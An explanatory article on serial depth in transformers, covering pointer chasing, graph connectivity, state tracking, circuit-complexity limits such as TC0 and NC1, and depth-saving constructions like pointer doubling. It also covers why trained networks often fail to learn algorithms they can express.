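# Serial depth in transformers, and why they do not always learn the iterative algorithms they can represent

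## What are serial depth and iterative algorithms, and what does it mean to represent one?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers in sequence to produce an output, and one run through all the layers is called a forward pass. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computations in which each step needs the result of the one before. The number of layers is the same for every input, which limits the serial depth of a forward pass.

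Many ordinary procedures, such as following a trail of references or tracking a pack of cards through a shuffle, repeat one small step many times, and each repetition starts where the last one ended. Researchers have asked whether a transformer with a given number of layers could carry out such procedures, and whether it will learn to in training. Transformers often don't learn procedures that they could carry out.

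### How a transformer computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. In the original model, each vector held 512 numbers. From then on, the network keeps one vector per position and does all its work by updating those vectors.

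A layer changes them in two steps. The first step, attention, moves information between positions, and it works like a lookup in a table where entries can match to a degree. Each position computes three things from its running vector: a query, which describes what to look for; a key, which serves as the position's own label; and a value, which is the content to hand over. The network scores a position's query against the keys, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values:

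Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Here the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, *d* is the number of entries in a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. When one key matches a query far better than the rest, it gets almost all the weight, and the average is close to a copy of that key's value. A layer contains several attention "heads" that run in parallel, each with its own learned weights. In models that generate text, a mask lets each position attend only to itself and the positions before it.

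The second step is a small feedforward network that applies the same weights to each position separately. It can transform the information attention has just brought to a position, but it can't bring in information from other positions.

Both steps add to the running vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. A result from layer 3 is still there for layer 30 unless a layer in between has removed it. Any intermediate result has to be stored in these vectors, so if a network follows a trail step by step, the place it has reached must be in them between one layer and the next. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at a position into a probability for each possible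 next token.

### Parallel work and serial work

The hardware can compute all positions in a layer at once, because attention at each position uses the vectors that the positions had when the layer began. Only the layers have to run in order.

Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer to process tokens in parallel, because this makes training fast. They compared it with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and carry a state forward. The number of sequential operations in a recurrent layer grows with the length of the sequence, while in an attention layer it is constant. A single recurrent layer that processes 1,000 tokens therefore performs 1,000 updates in a row. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers regardless of the prompt's length, so a longer prompt adds parallel work but no sequential steps.

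How many steps one layer counts for depends on what one takes as a basic operation. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) fixes a formal count, and for most purposes a simple rule is enough: as *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) puts it, the depth of a standard transformer between one written token and the next is proportional to its number of layers. (A model that writes out its steps and reads them back gets a new forward pass for every token, and so a longer chain.)

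Extra width often cannot make up for too little depth in a network. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, explain why by comparing Sudoku puzzles. In an easy puzzle, many blanks follow directly from the numbers already there, so several people could fill them in at the same time. In a hard one, each blank depends on others. Many easy puzzles may take the same total work as one hard puzzle, but extra helpers speed up only the easy ones. Width can sometimes replace depth, but the width needed grows exponentially, so Liu and colleagues want researchers to report the two separately rather than as a single figure for computation. They concede that this concerns the worst case. A problem may need a long chain of steps in general even if most instances found in practice have a quick solution, and a network trains on the instances it meets.

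### Iterative algorithms, and three tasks that call for them

An iterative algorithm applies one update again and again:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, input)

The rule *f* stays the same, the state *x* changes, and the number of rounds depends on the problem. A programmer writes this as a loop. An ordinary transformer has no loop, and each of its layers has its own weights. To run eight rounds in the obvious way it needs eight layers, or eight groups of layers, with a separate copy of *f* in each, and training has to produce every copy. (Looped transformers, which apply one block of layers several times, need only one.)

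Following pointers is the simplest task of this kind. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, arrange 16 numbered nodes in a closed cycle, list the arrows in shuffled order, and ask which node lies a given number of hops from a starting node. Here is such a list:

7→10, 2→8, 12→0, 15→4, 9→14, 6→13, 3→7, 1→15, 5→12, 11→6, 14→3, 8→5, 10→1, 0→9, 13→2, 4→11

Start at node 5 and take eight hops.

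| Lookup | Current node | Arrow to find | Its place in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5→12 | 9th |
| 2 | 12 | 12→0 | 3rd |
| 3 | 0 | 0→9 | 14th |
| 4 | 9 | 9→14 | 5th |
| 5 | 14 | 14→3 | 11th |
| 6 | 3 | 3→7 | 7th |
| 7 | 7 | 7→10 | 1st |
| 8 | 10 | 10→1 | 13th |

The answer is node 1. Nobody can start the second lookup before finishing the first, because the first lookup finds the 12, which determines which of the 16 arrows to follow next. Sixteen helpers would make each search faster, but the eight searches would still have to happen one after another. A cycle of 16 never requires more than eight lookups because, as Sesodia and colleagues point out, nine hops forward lead to the same node as seven hops backward. Memorizing the answers is impractical, since 16 nodes can form about 1.3 trillion different cycles.

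Attention can do each lookup in the table. The current node is the query, the left end of each arrow is a key, and the right end is the value. The obvious design therefore uses one layer per hop, plus an earlier layer to bring together the two ends of each arrow, which are separate tokens. Elhage and colleagues found that small language models learn a version of this circuit, which they named the induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves what came after it, and it appears only in models with at least two attention layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, chain *k* such lookups into a "*k*-hop" task and connect it with pointer chasing, an old problem in the theory of communication. One layer per hop is not a lower limit, because pointer doubling joins short jumps into longer ones and needs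 fewer rounds.

Graph connectivity is a branching version of the same thing. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with links (edges) between some of them, and the task is to decide whether a path joins two given vertices. One method marks a starting vertex, then all its neighbors, then all of theirs, and stops when a round marks no new vertices. Each round can handle every vertex at once, but the rounds have to happen in order, and reaching a vertex takes as many rounds as the shortest path to it has edges. The most rounds that any connected pair can need is therefore the graph's diameter, the greatest shortest-path distance between two connected vertices. A graph made of two separate ten-vertex chains has a diameter of nine.

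*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) writes the same method compactly with matrices. The matrix *A* is a table with a 1 in row *i*, column *j* if an edge joins vertices *i* and *j*, or if *i* = *j*, and a 0 otherwise. The repeated update is multiplication by *A*, and the entry for *i* and *j* in *A*ᵏ is positive exactly when a path of at most *k* edges joins them.

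The third task is state tracking, which *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) describes as working out the state of the world after a sequence of updates. For example, if five balls are in a row and we swap those in places 1 and 3, then those in places 3 and 5, the ball that began in place 1 ends in place 5. If we make the same swaps in the opposite order, it ends in place 3. Because the order matters, counting how often each swap occurs is not enough. Tracking a light switch is easier, because the answer depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even (its parity). Merrill and colleagues show that following chess moves in a certain notation contains the problem of tracking five objects through swaps, and they argue that evaluating code and following characters through a story do too.

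*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes how a transformer could do this one update at a time. Each position holds its own rearrangement until the position before it has finished. At layer *t*, position *t* combines the state so far with its own rearrangement to get the next state, so a hundred rearrangements take about a hundred layers. Recurrent networks are naturally suited to this task because they process the updates in order anyway. When Merrill and colleagues trained both kinds of network, a recurrent network learned to compose permutations with a single layer, but transformers with a fixed number of layers did not. Circuit complexity, the theory of what shallow circuits can compute, suggests that these transformers could not have done so for long sequences.

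### Four meanings of "can"

The claim that a transformer "can" follow pointers may mean that the function is expressible, so some setting of the weights computes the right answers. It may instead mean that the function is learnable, so training finds such a setting with a feasible amount of data and time. It may also mean that the trained network answers correctly on new examples of the kind it trained on or, more ambitiously, that it still does so when the inputs are longer or of a different kind.

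Researchers usually prove expressibility by constructing weights that work. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, call expressibility a prerequisite for trainability, but it does not guarantee trainability. Expressibility also means little if the inputs have a maximum size, because a large enough network can then store a table of answers, as Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) note in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. The interesting claim is that one network of fixed size handles every input length or, where that is impossible, that the depth needed grows slowly with input length. This claim is about the function a network computes, not the steps it takes, so two networks may give identical answers even if only one passes through the intermediate nodes in order.

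Training works by gradient descent. The weights start at random values, and a loss function measures how wrong the outputs are on a batch of examples. For each weight, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. The size of each move depends on a setting called the learning rate. Usually the loss depends only on the outputs, so a correct answer scores the same whatever method produced it. In the experiments of Sesodia and colleagues, for example, no part of the loss rewards the network for getting the intermediate nodes right.

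Those experiments also show that a transformer can fail to learn a task it can express. An ordinary 32-layer transformer failed the 16-node task in all five runs at a learning rate of 0.001, but solved it in four of five runs at 0.0003. Weights that solve the task therefore existed, but training at the higher rate did not find them. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on chained lookups that such networks can express. The transformers learned two-hop lookups only for the shortest inputs, of size eight, and never learned three-hop lookups. The reason may be the training budget, which stopped at 65,536 examples, since Sanford and colleagues did get transformers to learn *k*-hop lookups from data. The obstacle looks more basic for parity, because *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers cannot learn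 it once the inputs are long enough.

The standard reason for keeping test data separate from training data is that a network could memorize every training example and still be useless on anything new (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). But test data from the training distribution do not catch a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on that distribution without carrying out the intended algorithm. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 vertices, counting a graph as correct only if the network judged every pair of vertices correctly. The score was almost perfect on new random graphs but nearly zero on graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains.

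Lack of depth probably doesn't explain the failure, because Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified two-layer transformer can handle every graph of diameter up to nine, which includes the chains. They attribute the failure to a shortcut based on counting edges. In a random graph, two vertices that each have many edges probably belong to the same large cluster, so it is a good guess that they are connected. In a pair of chains, every inner vertex has exactly two edges, so counting edges can't show whether two inner vertices are in the same chain.

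A transformer that learns a task at one input length may still fail at longer ones. The four-layer transformers of Altabaa and colleagues learned a single lookup at every size up to 256 when they trained on that size. The researchers then trained only on sizes up to 32, using 27 combinations of model size and position encoding, and just five combinations produced a network that still worked at sizes up to 256. For composing permutations, *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers learn largely isolated solutions for each sequence length. A network that had learned one update and repeated it would not need a separate solution for each length.

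## What can a transformer of fixed depth not compute?

A transformer may fail on long inputs because training found the wrong weights, or because no single setting of the weights gives correct answers at every length. Such a setting probably doesn't exist for tracking rearrangements of five objects or for graph connectivity. The argument comes from circuit complexity, which sorts problems by the size and depth of the circuits that solve them, and it depends on an unproved conjecture.

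### Circuits and classes of problems

A circuit is a network of gates with no loops. Each gate computes a simple function of its input bits, such as AND, OR or NOT, and the last gate outputs the answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem at every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length *n*. Theorists compare families by how fast their size and depth grow with *n*. They usually require polynomial size, which means that the number of gates stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³.

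The circuits closest to transformers also contain threshold gates. A threshold gate counts the 1s among any number of inputs and compares the count with a fixed number, so a majority vote is a threshold gate set at half. With these gates, a circuit of constant depth can compute whether the number of 1s is odd, as in the light-switch problem. For each odd number *k*, one gate checks whether at least *k* inputs are 1, and another checks whether at most *k* are. An AND gate combines the two results, and a single OR gate combines the results for all *k*. The circuit has depth three regardless of the number of inputs.

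TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. It is the smallest of the five classes in this table.

| Class | What solves its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with threshold gates | Are more than half of the bits 1? |
| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows like log *n*, with at most two inputs per gate | Where do five balls end up after *n* rearrangements? |
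| L | Programs whose working memory grows like log *n* bits | Does a path join two vertices of an undirected graph? |
| NL | Programs with the same memory that may also guess, and answer yes if some sequence of guesses succeeds | Does a path join two vertices if every edge is one-way? |
| P | Programs whose running time is polynomial | What does a given circuit output on a given input? |

Memory of log *n* bits sounds tiny, but it can hold the number of a vertex, or of several. Each class contains the one before it:

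TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

About log *n* levels of two-input gates can replace one threshold gate, so TC0 lies inside NC1. A program can evaluate a circuit of logarithmic depth while storing only its current path through the circuit, so NC1 lies inside L. NL has the same memory limit as L but also allows guessing, so it contains L. A program with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many possible states, and searching all of them takes polynomial time, so NL lies inside P.

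The chain holds for uniform families, in which one program with logarithmic memory can print the circuit for any *n*. Without that condition, a family could have the answer for each input length built in and so "solve" problems that no computer can. Theorists generally believe that all five classes differ, but nobody has proved that any two of them do.

### From layers to circuits

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in uniform TC0. Limited precision here means that the vector at each position takes up at most *c* log *n* bits, where *n* is the number of tokens and *c* is a constant. That is enough to point to a few other positions, but not to store the whole input.

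The proof relies on lookup tables. A string of *c* log *n* bits has only *n*ᶜ possible values, so a table with *n*ᶜ rows can represent any function of it. A circuit of depth three can implement the table. NOT gates supply the negated bits, one AND gate per row checks whether the input matches that row, and one OR gate per output bit combines the AND gates for the rows in which that bit is 1. With 1,024 tokens and *c* = 2, the table has about a million rows.

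A circuit can then imitate one layer as follows:

1. The attention score for a pair of positions depends only on two short vectors, so a table of depth three supplies it. The circuit handles all pairs at once.
2. Softmax divides each score by the sum of all the scores for that position. This sum has up to *n* terms, too many for a table, but threshold gates can add *n* short numbers in constant depth. Call that depth *a*.
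3. Dividing a score by the sum and multiplying the result by a vector again involves only short numbers, so another table of depth three does it.
4. Adding up the *n* weighted vectors takes depth *a* again.
5. The feedforward step works on one position at a time, so a last table of depth three is enough.

One layer therefore adds 9 + 2*a* to the circuit's depth. Turning the tokens and their positions into the first vectors adds 3, so a transformer with *D* layers needs a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2*a*)*D*. For the 96 layers of GPT-3, this is 867 + 192*a*. A longer prompt makes the circuit bigger but not deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a program with logarithmic memory can print all these circuits, so the family is uniform.

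Merrill and Sabharwal's precision limit allows the transformer more precision than real hardware provides on long enough inputs, since hardware stores each number in 16, 32 or 64 bits however long the input is. The limit matters because earlier researchers had proved that transformers with infinite precision can run any computer program, since a number with unlimited digits can hold the entire input and more.

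The size of the circuit is a better reason for caution. A vector of 512 numbers at 16 bits each has 8,192 bits, so its lookup table would need 2⁸¹⁹² rows. A circuit that did the arithmetic directly would be smaller, but the theorem is about how depth grows with *n*, and it gives no useful estimate of what a particular model can do with a particular prompt.

TC0 includes problems that are not easy in the everyday sense. Threshold circuits can sort a list in constant depth by comparing all pairs at once and counting, for each item, how many others are smaller. They can also multiply and divide long numbers. Computational Complexity (2005) noted that nobody could yet rule out that threshold circuits of depth two solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Merrill and Sabharwal leave open whether transformers can solve everything in TC0 unaided, but they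 construct transformers that evaluate any threshold circuit of a given depth when the prompt contains a description of it.

They attribute the limit to the transformer's parallelism and suggest that any equally parallel architecture will have a similar limit, though they call this idea speculative. They add that the limit might help learning by narrowing the range of functions to search, but they have no evidence that it does.

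### Why permutations and connectivity are hard

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it by a very simple procedure. If TC0 contained even one problem complete for NC1, it would contain all of NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

Tracking five objects is complete for NC1, as David Barrington proved in the 1980s. His trick turns logic into shuffling. Suppose five balls lie in places 1 to 5. "False" leaves them alone, and "true" moves all five around in a cycle. For a bit *x*, let the cycle be 1→2→3→4→5→1, and for a bit *y*, let it be 1→3→5→4→2→1. To compute *x* AND *y*, perform the rearrangement for *x*, then the one for *y*, then undo the one for *x*, then undo the one for *y*. If either bit is false, the remaining moves cancel and every ball returns to its place. If both are true, the balls travel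 like this:

| Starting place | After *x* | After *y* | After undoing *x* | After undoing *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The combined effect is 1→3→2→5→4→1, which is again a cycle through all five places, so it can serve as "true" for the next gate. A NOT gate needs only one more fixed rearrangement, and AND and NOT together can produce OR. Each level of gates makes the sequence four times as long, so log *n* levels give a length of about *n*², which is polynomial. A network that could track the balls through any such sequence could therefore evaluate any circuit in NC1. This method fails with four or fewer objects, because all the moves cancel after a few levels.

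Connectivity is hard because it can encode any computation that uses logarithmic memory. A program with logarithmic memory has polynomially many possible states, and each state determines the next, so its run is a chain of pointers like the 16-node puzzle, only longer. If each state is a vertex and each step is an edge, the program answers yes exactly when a path joins its starting state to its "yes" state. A method for undirected connectivity would therefore solve every problem in L, and since undirected connectivity is itself in L, it is complete for L. If the program may guess, a state can have several successors and the direction of the edges matters. The same construction then makes directed connectivity complete for NL.

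If a fixed-depth transformer could track five objects correctly at every input length, TC0 would equal NC1. If it could decide undirected connectivity, TC0 would equal L, and if it could decide directed connectivity, TC0 would equal NL. It is safer to claim that connectivity is out of reach than that tracking is, because TC0 could equal NC1 and still be smaller than L.

These results apply to inputs with no maximum length. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that a transformer may solve such problems easily when *n* is small. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), they also prove that a number of layers that grows only in proportion to log *n* is enough for both tasks.

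### Why more width does not replace depth

A transformer remains within TC0 even if its width grows with the input, say as *n*². The lookup tables depend on short vectors and would become too big, but the circuit can do without them. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of polynomially many products of short numbers, and threshold gates can compute such a sum in constant depth. The circuit therefore has more gates, but its size is still polynomial and its depth still constant.

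Regular languages are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. Tracking five balls is an example, with one state for each of the 120 possible orders. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) state that a fixed-depth transformer can recognize the hard regular languages only if its width grows faster than any polynomial in the input length, again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. One such function is *n* raised to the power log *n*, which is about 10³⁰ for 1,024 tokens. Doubling the width of an existing model may let it handle longer inputs, but it will still fail beyond some length.

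### The conjectures in December 2026

AI models settled several old problems in complexity theory in 2026, so a conjecture that looked safe in 2022 is worth rechecking. As of early December, nobody has separated TC0 from NC1, L, NL or P, or shown that any of them are equal. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results that OpenAI released in October, includes a proof that coin flips add nothing to what programs with logarithmic memory can solve. *NL = UL* (Hoza, 2026) equates NL with UL, the class in which at most one sequence of guesses succeeds. Both results concern programs with logarithmic memory, but neither settles whether L and NL differ.

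In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The proofs show that circuits of additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant. This might look like a step toward separating TC0 from NC1. Theorists have long known that their main methods from the 1980s cannot prove strong limits on threshold circuits, a difficulty called the natural proofs barrier. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs end in a diagonalization, an old technique that should get around this barrier.

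Lance Fortnow is more cautious in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). He writes that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the result provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), published on December 3, he still sees no good approach to P versus NP.

But well-established conjectures can fail. Many hardness results relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with *n* variables, takes time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant *c* > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with a faster algorithm (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Aaronson then lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

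If someone proved that TC0 equals NC1, the argument about five objects would fail. A transformer might still be unable to do the task, because TC0 is only an upper limit on what transformers compute. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that transformers could help to test the conjecture that the two classes differ. If a transformer trained on an NC1-complete problem generalized perfectly to harder instances, this would hint that the problem lies in TC0. A failure to generalize would be much weaker evidence that the problem lies outside TC0, since transformers also fail to learn tasks that they can express.

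### Limits that need no conjecture

*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) observes that these transformers also cannot solve any problem that provably lies outside uniform TC0. One example from Merrill and Sabharwal's list is planning. The general planning problem, deciding whether some sequence of actions reaches a goal, is complete for the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Polynomial memory provably solves more problems than logarithmic memory, which is enough to solve every problem in uniform TC0. So no fixed-depth transformer with limited precision can solve every planning problem, whether or not the conjectures hold.

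Other unconditional results apply to simplified transformers. If each attention head attends to only one position, the network can solve only problems in AC0, the constant-depth class without threshold gates, which provably excludes even majority vote. Real attention averages over many positions, so this limit does not apply to it. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer of ordinary attention cannot reliably compose two functions once their domain is larger than the layer's parameters.

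Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first unconditional limit for decoders (the masked transformers that generate text) with several layers, in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. Their task is to apply *k* functions in a row, and the prompt lists the functions in reverse order. For example, a prompt might list where each author was born, then who wrote each book, and end with a question about where the author of a certain book was born. The positions in the list of birthplaces cannot attend to the later text that determines which author matters. In the full task, most functions also use part of the final question as an extra input, so the earlier positions cannot combine the functions in advance.

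In their proof, Chen and colleagues treat the blocks of the prompt as players who exchange messages, with one round per layer. Each player receives answers only from players earlier in the prompt, and the messages are too short to hold a whole function. Round by round, the researchers build a large set of different functions that all lead to the same messages. After *k* rounds, the last player has received the same messages for functions that require different answers, so it must get at least one of them wrong.

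A decoder with *k* layers cannot compose *k* functions unless its size grows as a power of *n*. With *k* + 1 layers, the number of parameters only needs to grow as a power of log *n*, so the extra layer reduces the required size exponentially. The proof does not rely on any unproved assumptions.

For models of practical size, though, the theorem applies only to prompts far longer than those used in practice. It covers a *k*-layer model reading *n* tokens when *m* is at most *n* to the power 1/16ᵏ, where *m* is the number of heads times the numbers per head times the bits per number. If the heads have 512 numbers in total, at 16 bits each, *m* is 8,192. The theorem then applies to a one-layer model only if the prompt has at least 2²⁰⁸ tokens, and to a two-layer model only if it has at least 2³³²⁸.

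The result also depends on the mask. Chen and colleagues note that an encoder, which has no mask, can compose the *k* functions with a number of layers proportional to log *k*. They also show that a comparable lower bound for encoders would imply the kind of result about threshold circuits that theorists have been unable to prove for decades.

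## How much depth is enough for inputs of realistic size?

Even if the usual conjectures hold, a transformer with a fixed number of layers may be able to solve connectivity and track five objects for inputs up to an enormous length. The required depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length, so a few extra layers are enough to double the length the transformer can handle.

### Pointer doubling

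Following a trail of *n* arrows seems to take *n* lookups in a row. Pointer doubling, a standard method in parallel computing, takes about log₂ *n* rounds. It joins pairs of one-hop jumps into two-hop jumps, pairs of those into four-hop jumps, and so on. In the 16-node cycle from the first section, the trail from node 5 runs 5→12→0→9→14→3→7→10→1, and three rounds find its end:

| Round | First half | Second half | Joined jump | Hops covered |
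|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5→12 | 12→0 | 5→0 | 2 |
| 2 | 5→0 | 0→14 | 5→14 | 4 |
| 3 | 5→14 | 14→1 | 5→1 | 8 |

Each round joins jumps for all 16 nodes, because it is not yet clear which jumps the next round will need. For example, round 2 uses the jump 0→14, which round 1 made from 0→9 and 9→14 before it was clear that the trail from node 5 passes through node 0. The three rounds take 48 joins instead of eight lookups, but a transformer can do the 16 joins in each round in parallel. A thousand hops take ten rounds, and a million take 20. If the number of hops is not a power of two, the method combines jumps of different lengths, so seven hops are a jump of one, a jump of two and a jump of four.

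Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer can do this for their *k*-hop task, which uses a string of letters instead of a list of arrows. A hop finds the last earlier occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. In the string "baebcabebdea", the first hop from the final "a" leads to a "b", and the second leads to the "c". They compare this to asking for the profession of John's mother when the prompt lists people's mothers and professions.

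Their transformer needs ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers for *k* hops (the brackets mean rounding down). It has one attention head per layer, and its vectors do not get longer as the string does. Eight hops take 5 layers, and a thousand take 11.

This does not contradict the lower bound of Chen and colleagues for composing *k* functions. Every hop in the string leads to an earlier position, so a masked transformer can combine hops in advance, which it cannot do on the prompts used for their bound.

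Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters, mixing questions of zero to 16 hops. Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops a network could learn. Networks with four layers did well on up to four hops, those with five on up to eight, and those with six on up to 16. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate jumps in the proof, which is good evidence that the networks had learned some form of doubling.

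A layer can sometimes do better than double. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks*, study chains of pairs such as 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, and assume simple rules for how information moves. The first layer brings together the two ends of each pair. In every later layer, a position collects everything stored at any earlier position that has an item in common with it. If the pairs come in the least helpful order, each layer doubles the stretch of chain that a position holds. In the most helpful order, a position can extend its stretch at both ends, which triples it. The part of the stretch that lies before the starting point is no use, so a transformer with *L* layers can take at most *S* steps, where

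2ᴸ⁻¹ − 1 ≤ *S* ≤ (3ᴸ⁻¹ − 1) / 2

and the exact value depends on the order of the pairs. The construction for *k* hops reaches exactly the lower figure. (For graphs, Ye and colleagues find a similar limit of 3ᴸ on the diameter that their simplified transformer can handle.)

For three layers, the formula gives three or four steps. Tian and colleagues trained three-layer transformers and tested them on pairs absent from the training data. On three steps, accuracy was 99.6% with vectors of 512 numbers, but only 9.6% in the narrowest network. With 512 numbers, accuracy fell to 46.1% on four steps, which the formula allows only for some orders, and to 25.1% on five. For 32 layers, the formula gives at least 2.1 billion steps, but this means little in practice because the rules don't limit how much a position can store.

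Doubling also requires the facts to be in the prompt, where each has its own position and can be joined to its neighbor before the network has determined whether it is needed. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to answer questions of two to four hops using facts recalled from their weights. They found that the number of layers required grew in proportion to the number of hops, without the saving that doubling gives, and that the amount of training data required grew exponentially. The depth probably grows this way because a network that recalls facts from its weights cannot look up the second fact until it has found the first.

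### Connectivity

In a graph, a vertex can have many edges, so there is no single jump to double. In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal instead keep a yes-or-no answer for every pair of vertices and update it in rounds:

*B*₀(*i*, *j*) is true if *i* = *j* or an edge leads from *i* to *j*.

*C*ᵣ₊₁(*i*, *k*, *j*) is true if *B*ᵣ(*i*, *k*) and *B*ᵣ(*k*, *j*) are both true.

*B*ᵣ₊₁(*i*, *j*) is true if *C*ᵣ₊₁(*i*, *k*, *j*) is true for at least one *k*.

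*B*ᵣ(*i*, *j*) is then true exactly when a path of at most 2ʳ edges leads from *i* to *j*, and *C* is true when two shorter paths can meet at vertex *k*. In the chain 1–2–3–4–5, the first round connects 1 to 3 through vertex 2, and 3 to 5 through vertex 4. The second round connects 1 to 5 through vertex 3. A shortest path in a graph of *n* vertices has at most *n* − 1 edges, so ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ rounds are enough to determine whether a path exists between every pair (the brackets mean rounding up).

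The prompt gives the graph as a table of *n*² tokens, one for each pair, followed by *n*³ blank padding tokens, one for each possible triple (*i*, *k*, *j*). Each round takes two layers:

1. At the position for (*i*, *k*, *j*), one attention head fetches *B*(*i*, *k*) and another fetches *B*(*k*, *j*). The feedforward step checks that both are true, which gives *C*.
2. At the position for (*i*, *j*), a head averages *C* over the *n* blank positions with the same two ends. The average is zero if no meeting point works, and at least 1/*n* if one does. The feedforward step turns this into the new *B*(*i*, *j*).

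Another 17 layers come before the rounds, mostly to calculate which pair or triple each position stands for. A final layer reads out the answer, so the total is 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers. With 32 layers, a transformer can decide connectivity for any graph of up to 128 vertices, and with 80 layers, for any graph of up to 2.1 billion.

The padding makes the second figure meaningless in practice. Even a graph with 128 vertices needs about 2.1 million blank tokens, and one with 2.1 billion vertices would need about 10²⁸. The construction also mixes masked and unmasked attention heads, while an ordinary language model has only masked ones.

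Blank padding tokens give a transformer more positions to compute in, but no more serial steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many padding tokens solve exactly the problems in TC0. If the network can also repeat a block of layers about log *n* times, it solves exactly the problems in TC1, where the circuits have logarithmic depth. In their survey *Looped Transformers*, Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) discuss another construction that uses both extra positions and extra depth. They point out that such a result can't be credited to depth alone, and suggest experiments that vary the two separately.

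*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) gives a related construction for a transformer that explores a directed graph and writes down each vertex it visits. With *k* ≥ 3 layers, the transformer can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead before it chooses the next vertex, so ten layers allow 129 steps. Ma and Sojoudi caution that a longer look-ahead does not guarantee a shorter search in the worst case.

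Sanford and colleagues show that a much shallower network probably could not decide connectivity. They compare transformers with a large group of computers that work in parallel and exchange messages in rounds. Each computer has far too little memory to hold the whole input. Together, they can simulate one transformer layer in a constant number of rounds. Some hold single tokens, others each compute the attention score for one pair of tokens, and the rest pass the results along.

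According to the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, these computers need a number of rounds proportional to log *n* to tell one cycle of *n* vertices from two cycles of *n*/2. If a transformer could do this with far fewer layers, the computers could simulate it and disprove the conjecture. The same argument applies to *k*-hop lookups when *k* grows as a power of the input length. The argument assumes that the width times the number of heads stays well below the number of hops (or, for connectivity, below the diameter). The conjecture is unproven, but researchers have looked for a faster parallel method for years without finding one.

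Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, prove that depth proportional to log *n* is enough for connectivity in undirected graphs, without any padding, if the width grows as a small power of the input length. For shortest paths and for reachability in directed graphs, their construction needs a width somewhat greater than the square root of the input length. These results leave out the constant factors, so they don't give a number of layers for a particular graph.

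### Rearrangements and other machines

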